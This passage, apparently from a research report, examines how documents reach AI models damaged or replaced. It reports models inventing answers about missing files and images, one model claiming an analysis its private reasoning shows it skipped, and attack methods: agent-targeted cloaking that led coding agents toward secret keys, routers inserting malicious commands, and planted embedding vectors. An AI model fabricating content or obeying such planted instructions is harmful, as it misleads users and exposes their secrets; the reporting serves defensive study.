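An upload can fail without an error because software often treats an empty document as a valid one. If the supplier sends the agreement as a scan with no text layer, an extractor that reads only stored text returns nothing. Unless the developer has added a check, the application still sends the model the office manager's request, "Summarise the attached agreement", without the agreement. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mirage* that when an image upload fails in this way, models tend to describe an image anyway instead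 of reporting that it is missing.

Some products also ignore file types they can't handle. In *Silent Truncation*, Bryan (2026) describes using AI models for months to review a set of technical documents. Several of the models ignored a source file in a specialised format, with no error message, until Bryan renamed it as a .txt file.

Bryan's main complaint was that Mistral's Vibe platform cut documents short. The longest had about 243,000 characters, but Vibe passed only roughly the first 45,000 (about 19%) to the model, stopping mid-sentence. This happened with both uploaded files and web addresses. The model then wrote what looked like a review of the whole document. Pasting the full text into the chat worked, and 45,000 characters of English is only around 11,000 tokens, so the limit was probably in the software that loads files rather than in the model's context window.

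A cut at a fixed length always removes the end of a document, which may be the part that matters. Bryan's document first argued that a certain system should exist, then described the design. The model responded warmly to the argument but never received the design. In a contract, the schedules and special conditions are often at the end.

Bryan discovered the problem only because another document had two equally important halves and the review ignored the second. When asked, the model replied that a limit of about 46,666 characters had cut this file and the earlier ones. A model's account of its own software is weak evidence, but the missing half supports it. This is one user's experience of one product in August 2026, and Mistral may have changed the limit since. The discovery also cast doubt on Bryan's earlier reviews by other models. Nobody had recorded which of them came from uploads and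 which from pasted text, so any of them might have covered only part of a document.

The Claude app shows an error message for PDFs of more than 1,000 pages. This is more annoying than a silent cut at page 1,000, but the user knows to split the file.

### Passages without their exceptions

Retrieval gives the model only part of a collection by design, and users may not realise that this can apply to a single file. In *How do we know if documents are passing cleanly to the LLM?*, a thread on the forum of Pickaxe, a platform for building AI tools, the developer thomasumstattd reports that the model sometimes received only part of an uploaded document and gave strange answers. The model had room for more than 500,000 tokens, so length was an unlikely cause. A reply pointed to a screen that shows which passages the search supplied, but it works only when user history is collected, and the developer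 had chosen the strictest privacy settings. The thread doesn't establish what went wrong, but it shows that even the person who built the tool couldn't see what the model had received.

Splitting can also damage a passage that the search does find. In a longer version of the valve agreement, the sentence "Payment is due in 30 days unless the goods are rejected" might begin at token 795, counting each word as one token. OpenAI's default settings produce passages of 800 tokens with an overlap of 400, so the first passage covers tokens 1 to 800 and ends with "Payment is due in 30 days". The second covers tokens 401 to 1,200 and contains the whole sentence.

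Because of the overlap, one passage contains the complete rule, but the search may not return that passage. Only the first passage contains the supplier's name, which is at the top of the contract, so a search for "When do we have to pay the valve supplier?" could easily rank the first passage higher. In a collection of thousands of contracts with similar payment clauses, other contracts could fill the rest of the results.

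Suppose the workshop received cracked valves and rejected them in writing on the third day. The model's answer, based on the first passage, is that payment is due in 30 days, so the workshop pays for valves it has sent back. The missing full stop is a clue, but it is easy to overlook because passages routinely begin and end mid-sentence.

Losing an exception is worse than losing a whole sentence. Let R mean that the workshop rejects the goods and P that payment is due in 30 days:

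- The page states: if not R, then P.
- The first passage states: P.

The second claim is stronger because it covers the case where the workshop rejects the goods, which the page does not cover. Removing five words therefore added a claim the author never made. In Liu and Ming's terms, the passage is unsound as well as incomplete. If the extractor had dropped the entire sentence, the result would have been incomplete but sound, and the model could have answered that it found no payment term.

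Numbers lose their qualifiers in the same way. If a table in a supplier's brochure is headed "Projected output, 2028" and is split across passages, the later rows arrive without the heading. "Brass valves: 40,000 a month" then looks like current output. A splitter that cuts only at the ends of sentences would keep the payment clause intact but wouldn't prevent this error. Repeating the heading in every passage would, but it wouldn't reconnect text to a definition or exception 40 pages away.

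### Summaries in place of the original

Some web tools pass a requested page to a second model, often a smaller one, and give the main model only the summary. This saves space, because a long web page may contain only a paragraph of relevant material. But the second model usually summarises the page to answer one question. If the office manager first asks about the price of the valves, the summary will give the prices and may leave out the deadline for rejecting a delivery. If she then asks about rejection, the main model won't have the deadline unless it fetches the page again.

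When the Claude app summarizes earlier messages in a long conversation, the summary can lose detail in a similar way. Claudekit, a third-party guide, lists two related features of Anthropic's API. One is *compaction*, which replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. The other clears the results of old tool calls, which can include the text of a file that an agent opened earlier.

The user may have no reason to suspect the loss, because the chat window can still show the full conversation. The office manager can scroll up and reread the agreement she pasted in, even if the model now has only two lines about it. Bryan reports an extreme case in which a product replaced a session with a new one that had the conversation but none of the source documents. The product gave no notice, and the model kept answering.

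### Answers about material that never arrived

Models can produce a convincing answer about a document they never received. In May 2024, Nilay Patel, an editor at the technology site The Verge, gave ChatGPT the address of one of his own articles and asked for a summary. The Verge blocks ChatGPT's browsing tool, so the model had nothing to summarise. Willison describes the summary as entirely invented in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*. Patel noticed because he knew the article, but most people who ask for a summary have not read the original.

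OpenAI later measured this behaviour by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, published in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 model gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for such cases by deleting important content from some requests, disabling tools in others, and rewarding the model for reporting that it could not complete the task.

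The improvement did not last. The table shows the share of answers that OpenAI counted as deceptive in the missing-chart test and in a similar test with a broken browsing tool.

| Model | Charts removed | Browsing tool broken |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2, lenient answer format | 54% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2, strict answer format | 89% | not reported separately |

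OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes part of the rise in GPT-5.2 to prompts with strict rules for the output, such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys such a rule can't report a missing chart. But the rate was 54% even when the rules were lenient, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1, so the format isn't the whole explanation. The jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the two system cards describe the scoring differently. The first counts deceptive responses, while the second counts any attempt to answer.

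Over the same period, the rate of deception in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. A single honesty score would have hidden that the newer model was worse at detecting a missing input.

Asadi and colleagues found the same problem in models from several companies. They wrote questions about images in 20 subject areas and sent them without the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

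Some of the invented details could do harm. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose photo of a mole fails to upload could therefore be told they have melanoma.

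Anthropic also tests for this. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders. It reports that Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material in 93.8% of them, up from 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model.

Progress then seems to have stalled. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports large improvements in several kinds of honesty but none in what it calls *input hallucination*, inventing or misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages. A review of the model's training also found cases where the model made up missing inputs. In a related example, the model had to solve a puzzle about a picture of an unfolded cube, called a net. Its private reasoning was "without clearer net, I'll go with B", but its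 answer to the user began "Looking at the net" and described an analysis it had not done.

A completely missing file should be the easiest omission to notice, because the model can check whether the request contains an attachment. A partly missing file passes that check, so these rates probably understate the problem for truncated documents.

Ordinary benchmark scores won't reveal a partial loss either. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), randomly deleting 75% of the image data before it reached two small models lowered their accuracy on a well-known test by only about 3%. The models had to say whether an object was in the picture, which they could often do from a quarter of the data or by guessing from what such pictures usually contain. Missing text is harder to work around in a contract, since a term such as the five-day limit in the valve agreement appears only once.

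### Whether to require a report of what was read

The software on the ingestion path usually has information the user lacks. It can count how many characters it extracted and how many it passed on, and it can record whether the model received a whole page, some passages or a summary. A rule could require every product to report this. For Bryan's document, a one-line report would have shown that 45,000 of 243,000 characters were read.

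The software should report any missing content, because models don't do so reliably. In Bryan's case, the model mentioned the truncation only when asked. In a separate test of questions with no proper answer, OpenAI found that GPT-5 declined to answer only 53% of the time, and o3 44%.

Commercial incentives are another argument for a rule. An essay credited to Claude, published by Hetzscholdt (2026) in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, argues that users see and criticise a refusal, while an invented analysis looks like success. It cites an OpenAI test of factual questions in which one model got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. Another got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would put the second model slightly ahead.

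Giving the report to the model as well as the user should make the model's answers more cautious. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it got fewer questions right than when they sent the same questions without mentioning the missing image. They interpret this as a more conservative way of responding. Losing some correct answers hardly matters for a medical image, since a lucky guess about an X-ray that never arrived is no basis for treatment. But a model that refuses to discuss a contract because one blank page is missing is unhelpful.

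Developers already struggle with this balance. Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, says Claude Opus 4.8 made fewer factual errors mainly because it declined to answer when uncertain, not because it knew more. OpenAI tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" as a fault in its models. If a model asked "Did you mean to send all 12 pages?" after every upload, people would soon get annoyed and click past the question.

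Notices have the same weakness. Any system that uses retrieval reads only part of its collection, so a rule requiring a warning whenever the model had not read everything would put one on every answer. Users would learn to ignore it, even when an upload had failed. A detailed record of what the model read also creates the privacy problem that the Pickaxe developer ran into, because it is a record of the user's documents.

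These objections apply mostly to interrupting the user, and much less to keeping a record. A product could store the counts for every file without storing the text, and show them to anyone who clicks for details. It could display a warning only when a file arrives empty, is rejected or is cut at a limit. Those events should be uncommon, and the software can detect them without judging what the document means. Programs that accept only an integer answer could receive the warning in a separate field.

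Counts would not catch everything. An extractor that ignores footnotes, or drops Word footers as some did in Li's tests, can still report that it passed on 100% of the text it extracted. A count would not help much with the split payment clause either, because the office manager would have to know that passage 1 ended six words into an eleven-word sentence. A better remedy there is for the software to supply the next passage automatically when one stops mid-sentence, so that the model gets "unless the goods are rejected" without anyone having to read a notice.

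## Content replaced by websites and intermediaries

Suppose the supplier publishes its terms as a web page, and the office manager gives the AI system the address instead of a file. The web server may send the AI system a different page from the one it sends her browser. She can then get the wrong deadline even if the page arrives whole, the extractor reads it correctly, and the model answers accurately from the text. This is *substitution before extraction*, in which the content is replaced before the software reads it.

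A website can replace a document's content with false text, and so can a service that relays requests between the user's software and the model. A better extractor or a stronger model wouldn't help, because neither caused the error. A screenshot of the received page wouldn't help either, since it would show the same false text.

### How a site recognises an AI reader

*Cloaking* means showing different visitors different content at the same address. Spammers used it on search engines two decades ago, but anyone who clicked the search result saw the real page and could notice the trick. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) point out in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* that the user of an AI agent normally sees only the answer, so nobody can notice.

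The easiest way for a website to recognize an AI system is by the name in its *User-Agent string*, a line of text that identifies the software and is normally sent with each web request. OpenAI's page fetcher sends the name ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic's sends Claude-User. Anyone can send any name, so a careful site also compares the network address with the ranges that AI companies publish. It can also check how the software sets up its encrypted connection and whether it runs the page's scripts. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) adds that a browser under automatic control often exposes a property that scripts can read, and that agents may fill in a form instantly.

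The names exist so that publishers can decide whether to admit AI readers. But a site that recognises an AI reader can also let it in and treat it differently:

| Treatment | What the AI system receives | Example with the valve supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An error or a block page | No terms at all |
| Reduction | Part of the page | The payment clause without its footnote |
| Replacement | Different text, items or prices | $14 a valve where a browser shows $12 |
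| Addition | The page plus extra text | A paragraph praising the supplier |
| Text addressed to the model | Instructions or advice for an AI reader | A request to recommend these valves first |

Only a refusal is obvious to the AI system. A reduction makes the ingested content incomplete, an addition can make it unsound, and a replacement usually does both. Sites that change their content don't always have a bad motive. Some send decoy text to unwanted scrapers. Others send a finished page to software that can't run scripts, which may give an AI system more of the page than it would otherwise get.

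### Separating cloaking from ordinary change

Researchers can test for replaced content by fetching a page once as a browser and once as an AI agent, but differences between the copies are hard to interpret. Any two fetches of the same page can differ, because headlines, advertisements and timestamps change. An AI fetcher also differs from a browser in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which difference the site reacted to. Chen and colleagues built a measurement system, PARALLAX, to deal with both problems.

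In its main test, PARALLAX uses the same program, network address and encryption settings for every request but changes the declared name. It fetches each page as Chrome, then under 15 other identities in random order, then as Chrome again. It also adds another Chrome fetch at a random point in the sequence. With two seconds between requests, testing a page takes about a minute.

The next step measures how far apart two copies are. PARALLAX cuts the main text of each copy into overlapping runs of five words. If A and B are the sets of runs in the two copies, their dissimilarity is the share of all the runs that they do not have in common:

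δ(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical texts score 0, and texts with no five-word run in common score 1. Let R₁ and R₂ be the first and last Chrome copies, and let P be the copy sent to the declared agent. The *displacement* of the agent's copy is:

Δ = min[δ(R₁, P), δ(R₂, P)] − δ(R₁, R₂)

Subtracting the difference between the two Chrome copies removes the page's ordinary variation. Using the smaller of the agent's two differences handles a page that changes partway through the sequence, because the agent's copy only has to resemble one of the Chrome copies. Suppose the two Chrome copies of the supplier's page differ by 0.10, and the agent's copy differs from them by 0.35 and 0.30. The displacement is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. This exceeds the main run's threshold of 0.05, so PARALLAX would flag the page.

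Displacement detects added text poorly, so a second measure counts the words in sentences that appear in neither Chrome copy, and again subtracts the page's usual turnover. This second measure covers hidden text and comments as well as the visible page.

PARALLAX uses the extra Chrome fetch to set its thresholds. It treats this fetch as another agent, but the browser is the same, so any difference it flags is a false alarm. The researchers used half the sites to choose thresholds that would flag the extra fetch on at most 1% of sites, then measured a rate of 0.9% on the other half. When they counted any difference in the text, they flagged the extra Chrome fetch on 7.2% of sites and fetches under AI names on 7.7% to 8.9%. Without this control, a study could have reported cloaking on about one site in twelve when nearly all of it was ordinary change.

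In a test on copies of 40 real articles, PARALLAX caught 97% of the planted changes overall, but only 42% of the smallest deletions, which removed a tenth of the text. Deleting an exception such as "unless the goods are rejected" would remove far less than a tenth of most pages.

PARALLAX would probably also miss a single altered word. On an unchanging page of 500 words, replacing "five days" with "fifteen days" alters five of the 496 five-word runs and gives a displacement of about 0.02. The second measure ignores a sentence if most of its three-word runs are in a Chrome copy, as they would be here. PARALLAX is therefore much better suited to finding inserted advertisements than to checking a contract.

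### What popular sites send to AI agents

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues ran PARALLAX on a list of the 10,000 most popular web domains. After removing domains that don't serve ordinary pages and counting national versions of a site as one, they had 4,705 distinct sites. A visitor that identified itself as ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74% of them, an altered page on 5%, and a refusal on 21%.

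| Declared name | Refused (% of sites) | Altered (% of sites) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chrome (the extra fetch) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Firefox | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude-User | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3 | 3.4 |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| ClaudeBot (collects training data) | 27.8 | 4.1 |

The unknown bot got an altered page on 2.9% of sites, so more than half of the 5% seems to be alteration that any unfamiliar program would meet. Much of the alteration was a shorter or differently arranged version of the page. The part specific to AI names was between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points, so the 5% is not the share of sites that deceive ChatGPT.

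The 21% also needs correcting, because the researchers could use the name ChatGPT-User but could not send requests from OpenAI's addresses. They asked Anthropic's real fetcher to retrieve 180 pages that had refused a program imitating it. The fetcher retrieved 77% of them and declined another 14% itself, mostly or wholly because of the sites' published rules or opt-outs. The sites blocked only 2%. The researchers did not run the same check with OpenAI's fetcher. An established AI company may therefore meet far fewer refusals than the 21% suggests, while a small developer whose agent identifies itself honestly may meet most of them. In a comparable test, 61% of the refusals met under an AI name disappeared when the same program claimed to be Chrome.

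Refusals are also hard to predict from a site's robots.txt, the published file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Of the refusals that on-demand fetchers received, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt did not exclude them. Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for site owners, served 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals. A setting at a delivery company could cause a supplier to turn away its customers' AI systems without knowing it.

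To measure the effect on answers, the researchers had six open-weight models summarise each page and answer a question about what the site offers, once from the browser's copy and once from the agent's copy. Another model judged whether the two responses would give a user materially different information. Two Chrome copies of the same page led to different answers up to 25% of the time, so the researchers subtracted that rate. After that subtraction, refusals changed the answer on 83% to 100% of pages, reductions on 61% to 78%, and replacements on 31% to 60%.

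An honest reply that the site had blocked the request would count as materially different from a summary of the page, and so would an invented summary like the one ChatGPT gave for Nilay Patel's article. This experiment did not separate the two outcomes, so the models may have given false answers less often than the figure for refusals suggests.

### Deception is easy but apparently rare

In a 2025 demonstration, Zychlinski built an internal website that gave people ordinary documentation for a programming interface. When the server detected an AI agent, it instead sent a page with instructions to prove the agent's identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer, including the command for finding the key. The deception worked on the coding tool Cursor with each of three models: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

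No person would receive that copy of the page, so the server didn't have to hide anything in white type, and a filter for hidden text would have found nothing to remove. But the test covered only one site and one tool, Zychlinski gives no number of trials, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. The attack was also meant to extract a secret, not to change the content of an answer. Getting a model to repeat a false price should be easier, because a price on a supplier's page is not unusual.

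After checking suspicious passages by hand, PARALLAX found only four popular sites that sent AI visitors text addressed to AI systems and withheld it from browsers. Two served documentation for coding agents, and a third added a preamble for AI readers. The fourth, a large news publisher, served a special page containing a bank's sponsored copy whichever AI name a visitor used. People and Google's search crawler got the page without the sponsored copy. Chen and colleagues don't name the publisher in their text, but the earlier report they cite about it is on *Time* magazine.

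Sites that try to influence AI systems mostly do it in the open. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page, 17% publish llms.txt, a publicly readable file meant for language models. About 70 sites use it to tell models how to describe them, which pages to prefer or which products to recommend. The share of answers that did what such a directive asked was 50.0% when the directive was removed from the text and 56.9% when it was kept. Warning the model that retrieved text is untrusted lowered compliance overall but left the gap almost unchanged, at 6.7 points. The office manager could open the file, so this isn't cloaking, but she has no reason to open it and it isn't part of the page she sees.

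The low count is good evidence that popular sites weren't routinely deceiving AI agents in October 2026. It is weaker evidence about attackers, who could set up a new site and wait for agents to find it through search. The study sampled about 2,000 less popular sites, a tiny part of the web. A site could also show its deceptive page only to visitors from a real AI company's address, and PARALLAX could have detected that only on the few hundred pages it requested through Anthropic's fetcher.

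### Why an intermediary can rewrite a request

Even when a website sends everyone the same page, the text may pass through another company before it reaches the model. Many developers connect to OpenAI or Anthropic through an *API router* (also called a gateway or relay), which accepts requests in one format and forwards them to whichever provider has the chosen model. A router offers many models through one account, often at lower prices or in countries where the provider doesn't sell access.

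Encryption doesn't protect the content from the router. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects data between the two ends of a connection, and the developer has set the router as the other end. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, the router decrypts the request, opens a separate encrypted connection to the provider, and sends the request on. Between the two connections, the user's prompt, any documents and any tool results are readable to the router. The reply comes back the same way. The router can change the request or the reply while both connections remain properly encrypted.

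The router can also alter the same document more than once. Most models keep no memory between requests, so the user's software sends the whole conversation again with each new message. If the office manager pastes in the valve agreement and asks five questions, the agreement passes through the router five times.

A request can pass through several routers in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets it from an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, a large router, to reach the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller and can't see the rest. An honest operator can also lose control of its software. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used router program, and gained access to every request and reply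 on the affected systems, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

Some routers openly change documents as a service. OpenRouter's *Message Transforms* describes an option that shortens requests too long for the model by removing text from the middle. It is on by default for models with a context window of 8,192 tokens or less. If a request and its answer need 10,000 tokens, OpenRouter will consider a model with room for only 5,000, so about half of the material might be removed. With the option off, the request fails with an error message. OpenRouter also converts PDFs when the chosen model can't accept files, which adds another extractor to the ingestion path. Both features are documented for developers, but the people who use their applications will probably never read about them.

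Hidden changes are no harder to make. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes a research program placed between a coding agent and Claude Opus that shortened tool descriptions and dropped old results from requests to save space. Neither the agent's software nor Anthropic's API could detect the edits. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, 2025) tested hostile changes in a laboratory by altering factual questions on their way to a model. The most effective method, a simple added instruction, succeeded up to about 85% of the time. The model had to answer from memory, so the test doesn't measure how readily a model would accept an altered document.

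### Altered replies

The best evidence of real tampering concerns models' replies. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment and executed every command that came back. Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code by rewriting the model's commands.

Two of the nine attacked only under certain conditions. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking the user, and only on projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both, so the true count is at least nine.

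The researchers also sent planted passwords and keys through the routers. Someone later used planted Amazon cloud credentials that had passed through 17 of the free routers, and one router emptied a small cryptocurrency wallet. This shows that people were reading and exploiting the requests, but not that they were changing them.

A router can make an agent read the wrong document by rewriting the model's command, even if the request is unchanged. If the model issues a command to open the signed agreement and the router changes the file name to that of last year's version, the agent will open the old version and read it correctly. Liu and colleagues report no such case. They counted a router as malicious only if it inserted a command or software package under an attacker's control, so a switch between two of the user's own files would not have qualified.

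In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues looked for inserted code at 20 relays selling access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and found none in 3,332 replies (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). This is compatible with the earlier result, because they chose relays with public prices and ordinary card or PayPal payment, while the earlier sample came mostly from informal marketplaces and public lists. Their test also had no passwords to steal and didn't run the returned commands, so it might never have triggered a selective attack.

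### Altered documents

None of these studies found a router or relay secretly changing a user's document. Such a change could explain several findings, but each has at least one other plausible explanation.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), Lin, Wan and colleagues tested whether ten gateways were dropping the early part of long conversations, which they call silent truncation. In their 25-turn test conversation, the user gives the model an identity and a preference, changes the preference midway, and later asks about both. With GPT-4o, OpenAI's own API passed all three memory checks in all five runs. One gateway passed the first check in three runs, the second in one and the third in two. Lin and colleagues can't tell whether it dropped the early part of the conversation or used a weaker model with a worse memory.

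Model substitution is common enough to be a serious alternative explanation. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services used in 187 academic papers and examined three of them closely. Of the 24 model connections tested, 11 failed a check designed to recognise the advertised model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the unofficial services. A different model behind the same name would explain such a drop even if the questions arrived unchanged.

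The most suggestive evidence is in the relays' own token counts. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to the relays and to the official APIs, and five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens. One short question came to 36 tokens on the official API and 4,416 on two of the relays. Four relays reported surpluses of about the same size, as one would expect if they were adding a standard set of hidden instructions. But a relay writes its own usage report and could be inflating the number. At the one relay where the researchers could compare a large surplus with the account balance, the customer paid for the extra tokens, whether or not they were real.

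Instructions added by a relay would leave the valve agreement intact but could still change the answer. In an early trial, Wu and colleagues told Claude Opus to decline explicitly when it didn't know an answer, and it got 6 of 40 questions right, compared with 20 without that instruction. A relay that quietly added a similar line could make a model decline a question that the document answers.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because these studies examined what came back to the user and could not record what the provider received. A rewritten command leaves traces when an agent runs it, but a changed delivery date in a contract would produce an ordinary-looking wrong answer, which the user would probably blame on the model. Signed receipts for requests, or routers that run in protected hardware, could provide the missing evidence.

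If relays do alter documents, they seem more likely to cut them short than to forge their contents. Providers charge for every input token, so a relay that bills a customer for 10,000 tokens and forwards only 6,000 keeps the money for the other 4,000. It can do this to every customer without reading the documents, whereas someone who changed "five days" to "fifteen" would need a reason to alter that particular contract.

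## Search indexes whose vectors do not match their text

If the AI system finds passages through a search index, someone who wants the workshop to miss its deadline for rejecting valves may be able to cause this by changing an embedding vector, without changing any document's text. The index stores a vector beside each passage. The search compares only vectors, and the software gives the model the text stored beside the ones closest to the query's. An unchanged passage can therefore fail to reach the model because other passages' vectors rank higher.

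Suppose the index holds this year's agreement, which allows five days to reject a delivery, and last year's, which allowed ten. If someone moves the vector of last year's footnote slightly closer to questions about rejection, that footnote can come first, and the office manager may get the answer "ten days". Both footnotes are genuine. A hash of either text still matches, and comparing either text with its page would show no difference. (The same kind of mismatch could arise by accident, for example if a faulty import attached every vector to the neighbouring passage.)

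Vector databases don't normally check that stored vectors match their text. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven popular products, including Pinecone, Qdrant and FAISS, and found none with a built-in check on the integrity of stored vectors.

### Vectors that someone else computed

The risk is greatest when the vectors come from an outside source. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts collections of text with ready-made vectors. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted vectors in copies of three such collections. For more than 93% of test queries, at least one planted vector appeared in the top ten results.

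They did this without knowing the queries, by placing vectors at the centres of clusters of real ones. If points spread out evenly in many dimensions, the squared distance between two of them averages twice the squared distance from either one to the centre. The centre is therefore about 71% as far away as a typical neighbour. With hundreds of dimensions, few neighbours are unusually close, so a vector at the centre is often closer to a query than any real vector. The attacker makes the vector first and adds the text afterwards, so the text can be bland and a filter that checks it may find nothing wrong.

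Devices that work offline also receive ready-made vectors. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) studied *knowledge packs*, which are signed updates that contain both passages and vectors. Publishers include the vectors because computing them on a small device is slow. In the researchers' earlier work, a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, took about 29 minutes to process 950 passages.

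The threat model assumes that the attacker controls the publisher's build pipeline, is an insider with a signing key, or can write to the vector store. All the text in the pack passes human review. The attacker chooses the vectors, knows the public embedding model and, in the worst case, knows which question to target. The device can compute its own vectors from the text.

A valid signature does not reveal the mismatch, because the attacker changes the vectors before the publisher signs the pack. To detect it, the device has to recompute the vectors and compare them with the ones in the pack.

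### The margin law

Search systems usually compare vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as the angle grows. A check might therefore recompute a vector from the text and accept the stored one if the cosine between the two is at least some tolerance τ. The largest angle it accepts is α = arccos τ.

Let θ_right be the angle between the question's vector and the right passage's, and let θ_rival be the angle between the question's vector and that of the nearest other passage. If the right passage ranks first, the *margin* is:

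m = θ_rival − θ_right

The attacker's best move is to turn the rival's vector straight towards the question by the full permitted angle. The rival is then at θ_rival − α, and it takes first place if:

θ_rival − α < θ_right, which is the same as m < α

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the *margin law*. The share of questions open to attack is the share whose margin is smaller than α.

Suppose this year's footnote is at 40 degrees from the office manager's question and last year's is at 42, a margin of 2 degrees.

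| Cosine tolerance | Permitted angle | Last year's footnote after the attack | First result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 39.44° | Last year's |
| 0.9999 | 0.81° | 41.19° | This year's |

A cosine of 0.999 still allows enough difference between two vectors to change the search result. If the attacker can also turn the right passage's vector away from the question, the total shift doubles. At 0.9999, the doubled shift is 1.62 degrees, which is still less than the margin.

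An operator can apply the law without running an attack, by measuring the margins of past questions in an index whose vectors match their text. For 300 questions, the law's predictions exactly matched the results of a simulated attack. The simulated attacker made the same move that the law assumes, so the match is stronger evidence that the arithmetic is correct than that the danger is real.

A search that doesn't rank the right footnote first isn't always harmful either. Most systems give the model several passages, so the right footnote might still come second, and the model might detect the conflict between the passages.

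### Why honest vectors differ

Two correct computations of the same vector often differ in the last few digits, so a check that allows no difference would often flag undamaged vectors.

Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the result. With rounding to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 twice leaves 1,230, because 1,234 rounds back down each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,238 rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order can depend on how many requests a server processes together, because the software divides the sums among processor cores differently. The same passage can therefore get slightly different vectors at busy and quiet times.

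These differences are usually tiny. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that vectors computed on a desktop and on the Raspberry Pi differed by at most 0.04 degrees at ordinary precision. But small devices often calculate with 8-bit integers to save time, which can make the differences much larger. A check had to tolerate a difference of 25.3 degrees to accept 99.9% of honestly computed 8-bit vectors from one small model.

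Recomputing vectors can reproduce them exactly under controlled conditions. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran three embedding models five times in each of eight configurations and got identical vectors within every configuration, but changing the numerical precision changed the vectors. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that results differed between two models of graphics processor but matched exactly on a second machine with the same processor. One company can match hardware and settings internally, but a customer who buys a knowledge pack would seldom have the publisher's exact set-up.

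Checking vectors against their text is harder still with a hosted service. In *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports sending the same short title to OpenAI's embedding service twice in a row. The two vectors were usually identical or nearly so, but in about a quarter of attempts their cosine similarity was 0.968, an angle of about 14.5 degrees. A check that tolerated a difference that large would be almost useless. The case may be unusual, since another user's 100 trials with different text showed only minute variation.

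A changed ranking is weak evidence of tampering, because the same vectors can return different results. Large indexes often search only approximately to save time. In the medical device study, rebuilding Elasticsearch's default vector index from the same data changed the results for 3 of 33 queries.

### How many questions are open to attack

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured margins for two embedding models, BGE-M3 and the smaller MiniLM, using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The median margin was 5.2 degrees for BGE-M3 and 7.4 degrees for MiniLM. The table shows the share of questions for which an attacker could displace the right passage. The last two columns assume that the attacker knows the passage and other questions about it, but not the wording of the user's question.

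| Cosine tolerance | Angle | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | BGE-M3, wording unknown | MiniLM, wording unknown |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 25% | 17% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 75% | 55% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.904 | 25.3° | 100% | 98% | 81% | 44% |

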